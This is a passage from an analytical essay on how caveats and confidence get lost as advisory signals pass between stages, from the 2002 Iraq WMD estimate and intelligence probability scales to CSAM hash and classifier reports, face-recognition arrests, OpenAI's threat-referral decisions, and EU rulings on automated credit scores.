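Many readers of a long estimate read only its *key judgments*, the summary at the front. The statement that Iraq "has" chemical weapons appeared only there. The officer responsible for the chemical section told the committee that he had meant the statement to sum up the main text. A similar statement in a 2000 assessment had begun with "We believe". The later statement left those words out, which made a judgment look like a fact. Analysts from several agencies later said that "We judge" would have reflected their views better.

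In the summary, the agencies also claimed that Iraq was developing small drones "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents". In the main text, they acknowledged that they had no information linking the current drones to biological weapons. As with the memory notes in Hu's experiments, the caveat still existed but no longer limited the claim.

The Air Force objected in a footnote that the drones were mainly for reconnaissance. Analysts at the State Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) agreed, but neither agency joined the footnote. The State Department's analyst cited the rush and said the Air Force had already recorded the objection. The DIA thought the main text was cautious enough not to need a footnote, so it did not formally object to the summary, which was worded carelessly. A reader who counted footnotes would have concluded that only one agency had doubts,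 when at least three did.

Another correction came too late. The agencies had learned that Iraq was trying to buy drone mapping software that covered only the United States, and wrote that this "strongly suggests" an interest in American targets. New information then indicated that the buyer might have ordered the software by mistake. A CIA analyst asked for "strongly" to be removed, but the request reached the officer in charge only after the agencies' heads had approved the text. The CIA director and his deputy decided to leave the wording unchanged.

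A Pentagon official had already complained in 1975 that the limitations of intelligence were often "buried in the text or listed only in footnotes or annexes" (Marchio, 2014, *If the Weatherman Can*).

### How one source came to look like several

"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi engineer who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq had built seven mobile factories for biological weapons. American analysts could not question him, and only one American official met him before the war. US Defense Department officers translated the reports of his interviews and passed them on.

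The 2002 estimate attributed the claim about mobile factories to "multiple" sources. The Senate Intelligence Committee examined what the others had actually reported:

- An Iraqi defector described mobile laboratories for research, not factories. In May 2002, five months before the estimate, the DIA had warned that he was unreliable and had made up some of his information.
- An asylum seeker described weapons production on trailers at an arms factory. The agencies had a single report about this from him.
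- Handwritten notes found in 1995 suggested that Iraq had once considered mobile fermentation equipment.

These sources support a general suspicion that Iraq was interested in mobile facilities but don't confirm the seven factories. The committee noted that most of the reporting came from Curveball.

Satellite images showed the sites Curveball had named, and a CIA analyst recalled that this "looked like more corroboration to us at the time". But the images showed no sign of the mobile factories. Anyone familiar with the sites could have described them correctly, whether or not Iraq was making weapons there. Finding the sites was therefore good evidence that Curveball knew the area but weak evidence that the factories existed.

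Elsewhere in the estimate, Curveball's reports also supported claims about weapons testing at a vaccine institute and Iraq's ability to build its own equipment. They were among the reports behind a claim about secret code names, too. A reader could easily have taken these passages as independent support for one another.

Doubts about the sources disappeared as the intelligence was passed on. The officer who interviewed the defector thought he had been coached and was embellishing. The DIA's report on the interview left this out and described the defector as "considered reliable". Even after the DIA's warning, he appeared as a source in the estimate and then in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

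The American who had met Curveball doubted him too, partly because Curveball had arrived badly hungover for an important appointment. When a CIA officer raised these doubts with the agency's biological weapons analyst, the analyst replied that there were multiple sources. The apparent agreement between sources had become a reason not to examine the main one. The day before Powell's speech, the American put the concerns in writing and warned against using Curveball as the "backbone" of the claim.

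According to the National Security Archive, both official investigations found that Powell's claim about biological weapons relied mainly on Curveball. The second, by a presidential commission, concluded in 2005 that Curveball was a fabricator, in a passage that the website 911plus quotes.

The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* recounts what CIA officers told the commission. Several remembered warning senior officials about Curveball, including the CIA's director and his deputy, but those two did not recall the warnings. James Pavitt, who ran the agency's spying operations, knew of problems in handling Curveball but did not know that he was the dominant source on biological weapons. A person can therefore know that a source is weak but miss the danger because they don't know how much depends on it.

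### Why the inquiry gives no failure rate

The Senate committee investigated a known failure. Such an inquiry can trace how a caveat disappeared, but measuring how often this happens would require a sample of estimates chosen without regard to whether they turned out to be right.

The committee found layering "in a few significant instances" and judged that the estimate accurately described the evidence on Iraq's ballistic missiles. The agencies also sometimes corrected themselves. They first thought one missile might have flown 300 kilometers, but after Iraq supplied technical data, they accepted in February 2003 that it had probably flown about 171.

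If Iraq had turned out to have the weapons, the same summary would still have overstated the evidence, but probably nobody would have spent a year investigating it. Estimates that proved correct may also have left out many caveats, and nobody has checked.

An inquiry also has trouble separating causes. The committee blamed "group think", a shared presumption that Iraq had the weapons. Analysts who were already convinced may have accepted a chain of reasoning they would otherwise have questioned. The committee found no evidence that political pressure had distorted the intelligence. It adopted its conclusions unanimously, but in a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Senate Intelligence Committee Report on Pre-War Intelligence on Iraq* (2004), its vice chairman, John Rockefeller, said that members disagreed about the role of pressure.

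### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

In 2004, Congress required regular checks on whether intelligence reports express their uncertainties properly. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015, with minor amendments since), gives analysts two sets of terms for likelihood.

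| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

*Confidence*, as distinct from likelihood, describes how good a basis analysts have for their judgment. It can depend on the quality and quantity of their sources, their reasoning and their knowledge of the subject. Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the two.

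Other rules in the directive address what went wrong in 2002. Analysts should describe the credibility of their sources, distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgments, and explain how a new judgment differs from earlier ones. Each agency must also review its reports regularly. If reviewers chose reports at random, they could estimate how often caveats go missing.

An older system, the *Admiralty code*, applies the same idea to individual reports. Military and police forces have used versions of it for decades. A letter from A to F grades the source, and a number from 1 to 6 grades the information. A means that the source is completely reliable, E that it is unreliable, and F that nobody can judge its reliability. For the information, 1 means that other sources confirm it, 5 that it is improbable, and 6 that nobody can judge whether it is true.

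A good source can pass on a bad rumor (B5), and a stranger can report something that others confirm (F1). F and 6 are important because they mean that the grader can't judge, which is different from a poor grade. The DIA called its defector reliable in the same sentence that described him as a first-time source, though a source without a record would more naturally have received an F.

The code can't prevent every error of this kind. The number 1 is justified only if the confirming sources are independent, and an analyst who mistook the reports about mobile laboratories for confirmation could have given Curveball's claim a 1 in good faith.

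### A likely event with little evidence behind it

Suppose analysts want to know whether an army depot contains chemical weapons. They have no reports about this depot, but 80 percent of the army's similar depots contain them. Following the directive, they could write: "The depot probably contains chemical weapons. We have low confidence in this judgment because we based it on similar depots and have no reports about this one."

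Now suppose an inspection would detect the weapons 90 percent of the time if they were there, and would give a false alarm 10 percent of the time if they were not. The odds before the inspection are 4 to 1. A positive result multiplies them by 9, which raises the probability that the weapons are there to about 97 percent. A negative result divides them by 9, which lowers the probability to about 31 percent. There is roughly a one in four chance of a negative result, so it would make sense to inspect the depot before bombing it.

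At a second depot, the analysts have already inspected the site and interviewed witnesses. The findings conflict, but the analysts again estimate the likelihood at 80 percent. There is little left to check, so waiting would help less. Since the likelihood is the same for both depots, the commander can tell which one is worth another look only from the statement about confidence.

Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* describes a real case that was more extreme. In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush about a nuclear reactor in Syria. Hayden was practically certain it was part of a weapons program, but the agency had found no other parts of such a program, so he could state this only with low confidence. Bush had said that the US would strike first only against an imminent threat, and he decided against an attack. The reactor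 was years away from producing material for a bomb, so there was also time to learn more. Israel destroyed it later that year.

A National Intelligence University paper, written in about 2019 and released by ODNI in 2024, argues that pairing a very high likelihood with low confidence makes no sense. In its invented example, it is plausible to say with moderate confidence that one country will "probably" invade another, but "nonsensical" to say with low confidence that it "almost certainly" will.

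That goes too far. A doctor can be nearly certain, before running any test, that a patient doesn't have a particular disease because the disease is very rare. Friedman and Zeckhauser use this example to distinguish certainty from evidence about the particular case. Similarly, almost all of a chatbot's exchanges are harmless, so we can be nearly certain that a given exchange is harmless before any detector examines it. The paper does have a point about communication, though. A reader who hears "almost certainly" and "low confidence" together needs an explanation that the labels don't provide.

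### Three meanings of confidence

"Confidence" can refer to several things, and Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that analysts should report three of them separately:

- *Reliability of available evidence* is how far a judgment rests on evidence about the case, as opposed to prior assumptions.
- *Range of reasonable opinion* is how widely well-informed people could disagree about the probability.
- *Responsiveness to new information* is how much the judgment might change with the further study that time and resources allow.

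During the search for Osama bin Laden, further study came to promise little even though the evidence was still circumstantial and the range of expert opinion was still wide. The head of the CIA team looking for him put the chance that he was in a particular compound in Pakistan at 95 percent, while the agency's deputy director put it at 60 percent. President Barack Obama first asked for more information. By spring 2011, the agencies had run out of practical ways to get it, and waiting risked letting the people in the compound escape. Obama ordered the raid.

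Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether these distinctions affect people's decisions. They recruited 223 military officers and civilian officials at the US National War College and gave them three scenarios: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. They randomly varied the stated probability by 15 percentage points, for example from 60 to 75 percent. They also varied whether the evidence was reliable, whether the analysts disagreed, and whether further investigation could change their assessment. Participants rated the proposed action on four seven-point scales.

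Each of the three kinds of confidence affected at least two of the ratings. Participants were most willing to delay when further investigation could change the assessment, whether or not the analysts disagreed (5.3 and 5.2 points). When it was unlikely to, their willingness was slightly lower if the analysts disagreed (5.0) and lower still if the analysts agreed (4.3). A single confidence level would not have shown this difference.

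In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated all three kinds of confidence for each one. They gave all three the same rating only 17 percent of the time. The differences followed consistent patterns from question to question, so carelessness alone doesn't explain them. For instance, participants thought they had good evidence about Hillary Clinton's chances of becoming president, but they also thought reasonable people could disagree.

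People without special training can therefore distinguish different aspects of uncertainty if asked about each one. But the experiments didn't test whether the ratings were accurate, or whether separate ratings lead to better decisions. The scenarios also stated each kind of confidence in a clear sentence, and real reports often don't do that.

### Whether readers use the scales

The DIA tried two separate scales in 1976. Marchio describes how its analysts began adding percentages to selected reports to show how likely a judgment was to be true, and letters from A to C to show their confidence in the source material. The DIA's director thought that if weather forecasters could use percentages, analysts could too.

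The DIA asked 750 readers for their opinions and received 128 replies. Respondents mostly welcomed the percentages but showed little enthusiasm for the letters, so it kept the percentages and dropped the letters. Only about one in six readers replied, and the survey measured what they liked, so it can't show whether the letters improved anyone's decisions. It does suggest that a second grade needs an obvious use, or readers will see it as clutter.

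Readers also misunderstand the words for likelihood. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, in *Verbal probabilities* (2019), gave 924 people eight sentences from US intelligence reports containing phrases such as "very unlikely". Participants estimated the lowest and highest probability the writer could have meant. One group saw only the words. The others could click a link to the ICD 203 table, point at the phrase to see the numbers, or read them in brackets right after it.

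The researchers measured how much each participant's range overlapped with the official one. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5 to 20 percent. If a participant took it to mean 1 to 15 percent, the two ranges would share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53 percent. The average overlap was 32 percent with words alone and 66 percent with the numbers in brackets. The link and the pop-up made no substantial difference. In an earlier study of climate reports, which Wintle and colleagues cite, participants opened the table only about one time in eight.

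Even 66 percent is low, given that participants could have copied the numbers in front of them. Some presumably adjusted the official range to match their own views. The participants were members of the public, more than half from Australia, and intelligence officials may know the official ranges better. But a definition evidently does little for most readers if they have to look it up.

### Why confidence levels remain inconsistent

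Likelihood has an official table, but ICD 203 doesn't define "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence. It only lists what confidence may depend on. According to the paper that ODNI released, most agencies use these three levels but disagree about the criteria. They all put the most weight on the quality of the sources. Some also consider how many assumptions the analysts made, how hard the question is, or whether someone may be trying to deceive them. The same judgment, based on the same evidence, could therefore get high confidence from one agency and only moderate confidence from another.

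The paper attributes part of the confusion to the concept of confidence itself. Good sources make an analyst more confident, but they also affect how likely the event seems, so the confidence and likelihood scales partly measure the same thing. Analysts also seem to choose "moderate" by default, so the label gives readers very little information.

Repeated attempts at clearer guidance had not solved the problem by 2019. After senior officials complained that they didn't understand the statements, a deputy director of national intelligence called in 2013 for separate sentences on likelihood and confidence, which ICD 203 adopted in 2015. The paper lists four options without choosing one: better guidance, a more rigorous definition, a replacement for confidence levels, or no change.

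In the 2002 estimate, the agencies listed Iraq's possession of chemical and biological weapons under "high confidence", a label they did not define. As Friedman and Zeckhauser point out, it could have meant that the claim was about 90 percent likely, or that most analysts agreed it was 60 percent likely.

### What software can borrow

An AI pipeline can easily store likelihood and the evidence behind it in separate fields. The nurse's record could contain the classifier's score, a note that the classifier had seen only one exchange, and a note that nobody had read the rest of the conversation. The last note corresponds to responsiveness to new information. A closer look could change the result, so the next stage has a reason to escalate the case before deciding it.

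The table of likelihood terms is harder to apply to a classifier, because translating the nurse's score of 0.62 into "likely harmful" would be justified only if the classifier were well calibrated. Calibration is easier to check for a classifier than for an analyst, since a company can check the classifier's scores against thousands of cases, while analysts rarely see the same situation twice.

The practice of naming sources also transfers well to AI pipelines. If each claim in the Iraq estimate had carried an identifier for its original source, a simple program could have counted how many came from Curveball. When the DIA withdrew its support for the defector, the program could also have listed every claim that relied on him. But identifiers can't show that the same person coached two sources, or that two detectors learned from the same mislabeled examples.

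AI pipelines lack the shared professional judgment that helps intelligence analysts interpret confidence levels. An analyst who reads "moderate confidence" can draw on years of training and call the colleague who wrote it, while a router applies the same rule to the word "moderate" whatever the previous stage meant by it. Even with their training, analysts have struggled to agree on what the word means. If a pipeline passes on only a confidence level, whoever programs the next stage decides what it means.

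## Advisory outputs that led to police reports, arrests and refused services

Police officers and banks often act on labels that another organization's software produced. Court rulings, company disclosures and news investigations show how some of these labels passed from stage to stage, including what information each stage had, what it added and what it did.

### How a medical photo led to a police investigation

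US law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) when they become aware of it. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC tries to work out where the offense took place and passes the report to the police there. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025 and escalated about 53,000 of them, or one in 400, as urgent, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

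Platforms find most of this material with two kinds of detector. One calculates a *hash*, a short code derived from a file, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. NCMEC's analysts check an image at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. The other is a classifier that looks for abuse images nobody has identified before, and its output is always a guess.

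In 2022, Kashmir Hill described in The New York Times what happened after one such guess. In February 2021, a San Francisco father whom Hill calls Mark photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the photos to his Google account.

| Stage | What it had | What it added | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's classifier | The photos | A guess that they showed abuse | Sent them to a reviewer |
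| Google's reviewers | The photos and the account | A human judgment, and a video they also found suspicious | Closed the account and reported Mark |
| NCMEC | Google's report | The likely location | Alerted the San Francisco police |
| Police | Mark's Google data, obtained with warrants | His messages, searches and location history | Found that no crime had occurred |
| Google, on appeal | The police report | Nothing | Kept the account closed |

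Google's reviewers, the first human stage, looked at the photos, but the medical reason for them wasn't visible. Google's head of child safety operations told Hill that the reviewers had seen no rash or redness. The police had far more information and reached the best-informed judgment in the chain. That judgment closed their own case but had no effect on Google's decision, so Google's less-informed judgment still determined what happened to the account.

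Closing the account also made the mistake harder to correct. Mark's email and phone service were both from Google and no longer worked, so the investigator couldn't reach him. Hill found a second father, in Houston, with a very similar story. NCMEC had counted both men's sons among more than 4,260 potential new child victims that year.

### A million reports that were almost all wrong

Hash matches have a better reputation than classifiers, but they can also be wrong. Some hashes match only exact copies. Others are designed to recognize resized or compressed images, and if the cut-off for similarity is too loose, they match unrelated pictures.

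In 2025, Amazon scanned billions of files from the public web before using them to train AI models. It removed 1,098,047 suspected abuse images and videos and reported them to NCMEC. People later reviewed the files and confirmed 4,376. Amazon classified the other 99.6 percent as false positives and retracted 1,093,671 reports.

Removing a million files from a collection of billions barely shrinks it, so it can make sense to remove every match even if only one in 250 is real. A report to NCMEC has much greater consequences, yet Amazon both removed files and reported them on the basis of the same unchecked matches. If it had first examined a random sample of 400 matches, it would have expected to find about two real ones. Platforms have a reason to report too much, since they risk large fines for knowingly failing to report.

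For about a year, other people had to interpret the reports without knowing how weak they were. NCMEC recorded 67,000 reports related to generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and without them the increase was roughly sixfold instead of 22-fold. *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star, mentioned that not all such reports turn out to be correct. But a specialist writing for Stanford CIS, a center for internet law, understood from Bloomberg's reporting that all of Amazon's reports had flagged known abuse of real victims. This was a reasonable reading of "hash match", but it was wrong for 99.6% of the reports.

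The false reports probably led to few police investigations, because they contained no usable information about offenders or victims. NCMEC separates *referrals*, which contain enough information for police to act on, from *informational* reports, which don't. These categories are based on how useful a report is, so a false accusation that includes a name and address could still be classed as a referral.

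Police officers have trouble telling strong reports from weak ones. In *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) identify this as a central problem of the system. They interviewed 66 people from platforms, NCMEC and the police, and concluded that the CyberTipline is enormously valuable and leads to the rescue of children, but that officers can't reliably choose which reports to investigate first. One of their simpler proposals, mentioned by Newser, is for platforms to label widely shared memes as such so that officers can set them aside.

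### Whether anyone had opened the file

American courts have had to decide how much a hash match allows the police to do. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a company has already searched something, the police may repeat that search without a warrant, but they need one to go further.

In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four of Wilson's email attachments to images that its staff had previously classified as abuse. Google reported them with the code "A1", which stands for a sex act involving a young child. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened the files. A police agent opened them without a warrant and used what he saw to obtain warrants for Wilson's email account and home.

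The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found the search unlawful and overturned the conviction. It rejected the government's argument that the agent had only repeated Google's search. Google's report had told the agent the general type of image, but he learned exactly what the images showed by opening the files.

In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit appeals court in New York also ruled that a hash match did not allow police to open a file without a warrant, though it thought a match might well be enough to obtain one. The court still upheld Maher's conviction because the police had relied in good faith on the law as they understood it.

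Two other federal appeals courts had ruled the opposite way, in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and *United States v. Miller* (2020). In *Miller*, the court reasoned that a match made it virtually certain what the file contained, so opening it told the police nothing important that Google hadn't already found. That reasoning depends on how reliable the detector is. Google's matches may well have been close to certain, but Amazon's show that a result can be called a "hash match" without being that reliable.

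These rulings are about *provenance*, not whether the files were illegal. The same code, "A1", permits different actions depending on whether a person had looked at the file. Grossman and colleagues found that platforms often don't say whether anyone had. When they don't, NCMEC can't open the file, because a federal court has treated NCMEC as part of the government, and the police need a warrant, which takes time. The warrant requirement protects people from searches based on an unchecked match, but it also slows urgent cases.

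### Face matches marked as leads

Face-recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database and returns the most similar faces. If the database holds 10 million people and the software wrongly matches one in a million to a blurry image of a thief, it will return about ten innocent people, plus the thief if he is in the database. Each match then has at most a 1 in 11 chance of being correct.

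American police departments usually call a facial recognition match an *investigative lead*, meaning a reason to look for evidence. In 2019, the Michigan State Police sent Detroit officers such a lead in a shoplifting case, with an old driver's license photo of Robert Williams as the match. The document stated in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and not probable cause for an arrest.

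Detroit police put Williams's license photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor for the store, who picked him. She had not witnessed the theft in person and had only watched the surveillance video, so she was repeating the software's comparison of a license photo with the same footage. Anyone the software selects will resemble the thief, so a person making the same comparison is likely to pick him whether or not he is guilty. The line-up therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it added almost no evidence of guilt, but in the file it looked like an eyewitness identification.

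Officers arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. Williams had an alibi that the police could have checked, according to Hill, who reported the case for The New York Times. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a line-up that directly follows one.

An independent fact would have been much more useful. Suppose that 90 percent of guilty suspects' phones were near the store at the time, compared with 1 percent of innocent people's. Odds of 1 to 10 that a matched suspect was guilty would rise to 9 to 1 if the suspect's phone had been there, and fall to about 1 to 100 if it had not.

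The Washington Post investigated in January 2025 how often police skip confirming face recognition matches. Biometric Update reports that 23 of the police departments the newspaper examined had detailed records of using the technology, while 17 others gave too little detail to tell whether officers had tried to confirm matches. Fifteen of the 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of these arrests violated the departments' own rules, according to the newspaper's summary for the Online Journalism Awards.

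The figure of 15 out of 23 counts departments that made at least one such arrest, so it doesn't measure how many arrests they made. But the investigation shows that labeling a result a "lead" often didn't limit what officers did. In the article's text, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, one police report called an unconfirmed result a "100% match", and another said the software had identified a suspect "immediately and unquestionably".

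The article counted at least eight wrongful arrests. Fortune (2025) reports that police often failed to ask for alibis and ignored contradictory evidence, including DNA. One of the eight, Christopher Gatlin, spent more than 16 months in jail in Missouri before prosecutors dropped the charges in 2024, according to the AI Incident Database.

Another man, Jason Vernau, spent three days in jail in Miami over a fraudulent check. The software had identified him correctly, and he had been at the bank that day, but on legitimate business. The police treated the match as evidence that he had committed the fraud, although it was strong evidence that he had been in the bank and almost no evidence of the crime.

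Such arrests have continued. The ACLU, a civil liberties organization that represented Robert Williams, lists more than a dozen up to August 2025. They include the April 2025 arrest in New York of Trevis Williams, who was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described.

In another case, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 for a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. The Daily Record (2026) reports that she spent about six months in jail before the charges were dismissed. The Fargo police said they had taken "additional investigative steps independent of AI" before seeking charges. That answers the criticism only if those steps could have given a different result. For example, comparing the suspect with more photos of Lipps would be independent of AI, but it would test the same resemblance again.

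### An account that OpenAI banned but did not report

A signal can also have too little effect. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eleven days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

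O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to inform the police. They found a violation but no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral.

Her messages had described gun violence scenarios over several days, according to Newser's *Before Mass Shooting, OpenAI Flagged Teen's Activity* (2026), which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. About a dozen employees knew of the messages, and some debated whether to alert the police. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police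 and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. The allegation relies on whistleblowers quoted in the Journal, and no court has ruled on it yet.

The reviewers had to judge from the same messages whether the user had broken the rules and whether the user would soon attack someone. The evidence of rule-breaking was strong and led to the ban, but the evidence of a coming attack was much weaker. If, for example, one in 1,000 people who write such messages goes on to attack somebody, reporting all of them would produce 999 mistaken reports for each correct one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the police do with a report and how much harm would result from failing to report an attacker.

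A ban is an odd response to the second claim, though, because it doesn't stop a person from buying a gun, and it ends the conversations in which the company might have noticed a plan becoming more concrete. Van Rootselaar also had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had published her name. A referral would have been an escalation in the sense of a cascade, because the police can look for things that OpenAI can't see, such as weapons in the house or earlier emergency calls. But a referral can do more than prompt a closer look, because it can also lead directly to an armed visit.

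### Looser criteria for telling the police

OpenAI has since changed its criteria for reporting accounts. In August 2025, it described its standard as "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", in a passage that Al-Sibai quoted in Futurism. Its April 2026 policy refers to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time. Psychologists and other experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the banned account if it discovered the account today.

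This assurance is weak evidence that the new criteria are better, since almost any loosening would include the case that prompted it. The downside is the number of harmless people the new criteria also include. Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Canada's AI minister wanted OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to report it. Comparing the result with what those users had done in the meantime could have given at least a rough idea of how many reports the new criteria produce for each real danger.

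The Next Web (2026) points out that OpenAI's changes are voluntary and that Canada has no law requiring AI companies to report threats. The Canadian law clinic CIPPIC considers the lack of a legal framework the deeper failure. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, wants companies to disclose more about how they make these decisions rather than report more people.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the authorities between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many concerned specific people, how many led to charges, or how the number compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of the year. The law requires those reports, and an officer can check one by looking at a file. A referral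 about future violence is a prediction, which is much harder to check.

### Fifty-four days in custody in Brazil

In the BBC report *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, Diniz (2026) describes a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who exchanged messages with ChatGPT for about two months. He wrote that he enjoyed seeing people suffer and had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and his eight-year-old son. OpenAI informed the FBI, which contacted the Brazilian authorities. The state police received the case on June 16, 2026, and arrested him on June 19. They believed he planned to kill the boy by June 20.

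The messages alone were much stronger evidence than a general interest in violence, because they described a step he had already taken. A child's life might have been at risk the next day, so the police had good reason to act before checking everything.

Their search of his home did add evidence. According to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), which relays a later BBC report, officers found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied into a noose. The head of the investigation said that everything the platform had reported was confirmed, but the findings don't establish that much. The rope fits the suspected plan to take his own life, but the bottles could support a plan to poison someone only once a laboratory had identified their contents. Testimony from the person who supposedly refused the money would be better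 evidence than the rope or the bottles.

The farmer denies that he meant to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. The lawyer complains that OpenAI passed on only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not tell whether he had raised a subject himself or was answering a question. On August 13, a judge released him because the police had taken too long, but required him to wear an electronic tag and banned him from contacting the boy. By late September, prosecutors had not charged him. Evidence that justifies an emergency arrest doesn't automatically justify 54 days in custody, when there has been time to collect more.

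### When a score counts as the decision

In all of these cases, the organization that produced the signal could say that someone else had decided what to do with it. The EU's Court of Justice examined that argument in C-634/21, a case about credit scores decided on December 7, 2023.

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had calculated her score. The company told her the score and described its method in general terms, but called the details a trade secret. It also said that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions.

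Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. SCHUFA argued that it had processed data automatically but had not made a decision. The bank had made the decision, though not necessarily by automated means.

The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. It interpreted "decision" broadly and relied on the German court's finding that a poor score leads a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It also argued that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in the law. The applicant has a right to an explanation of an automated decision, but the bank can't explain a score it didn't calculate, and SCHUFA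 would not have to explain it.

Such decisions remain lawful if they are necessary for a contract, permitted by law or made with the person's explicit agreement. The person can generally ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. In a later case, C-203/22, a company refused a woman a mobile phone contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled in February 2025 that people in her position must receive an understandable explanation of how the company used their data to reach the result.

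The Court did not specify what counts as "strongly". One could measure a bank's reliance on the score by comparing similar applicants who have different scores and seeing how often the outcome changes. How often the bank agrees with the score is less informative, because a bank that examined every application carefully would also often agree with an accurate score.

By this reasoning, the score of 0.62 in the nurse's case is effectively the decision, because the router always switches models above 0.60. Being switched to a weaker model would probably not affect her significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, but losing an account she needs for work might.

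### The exemption for preparatory tasks

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also addresses systems that only contribute to a decision. It classifies some uses as *high-risk*, such as assessing creditworthiness or judging the reliability of evidence in criminal cases. Providers of these systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption covers four kinds of system:

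- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The Act's introduction illustrates the last of these with modest tasks, such as indexing files, searching them and translating documents. A broader reading could cover almost any advisory output, since a risk score also prepares an assessment. But a system that *profiles* people, meaning it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as their reliability or behavior, is always high-risk if its use is on the list. A credit score like SCHUFA's therefore can't qualify as preparatory.

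The exemption depends largely on what a system is *intended* to do, which the provider defines. The provider also makes the first assessment of whether the exemption applies and must document it. In the SCHUFA ruling, the Court looked at what recipients actually did with the score. A system can begin as a harmless sorting tool and become decisive when a busy office stops reading the files, as in the *role mismatch* that Xia and colleagues describe. The provider may not learn of the change.

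The Act is more specific about face recognition. The police may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a match from recorded footage. Two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it if the system identifies people at a distance, although the law can exempt the police where this would be disproportionate. If both people only compare the same two pictures, they may repeat the error in the Detroit line-up.

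Many chatbot safeguards fall outside this scheme because the list doesn't include a private company's decision to refuse an answer or close an account.

### Who answers for an advisory label

There are good reasons to let a label such as "investigative lead only" limit the responsibility of whoever issued it. The Michigan State Police correctly described their match as only a lead, and Detroit's officers were in a position to ask Williams where he had been. Someone who can check a claim and chooses not to should bear most of the blame. If people who issue weak signals had to answer for every misuse, they might stop sharing them, including some that lead to the rescue of children.

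A label also protects people less than it seems to. Standard warnings like the COMPAS cautions seem to have little effect on decisions. An output's author may know that recipients almost always follow it, and may be selling it for that reason. If the author only advises and the recipient only follows advice, the person affected has nobody to complain to. This gap concerned the Court in the SCHUFA case.

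The two positions disagree less once one asks whether the recipient could realistically have checked the signal. Detroit's police had the footage, the suspect's name and plenty of time. A bank that receives a number calculated by a secret method can't check that number, even if it can check the applicant's income. An advisory label is a fair limit on the issuer's responsibility in the Detroit case, but a poor one in the bank's. The label also becomes less convincing once the issuer has learned that recipients routinely ignore it. After the first few wrongful arrests, a police laboratory that sends out leads can no longer assume that the label is enough.

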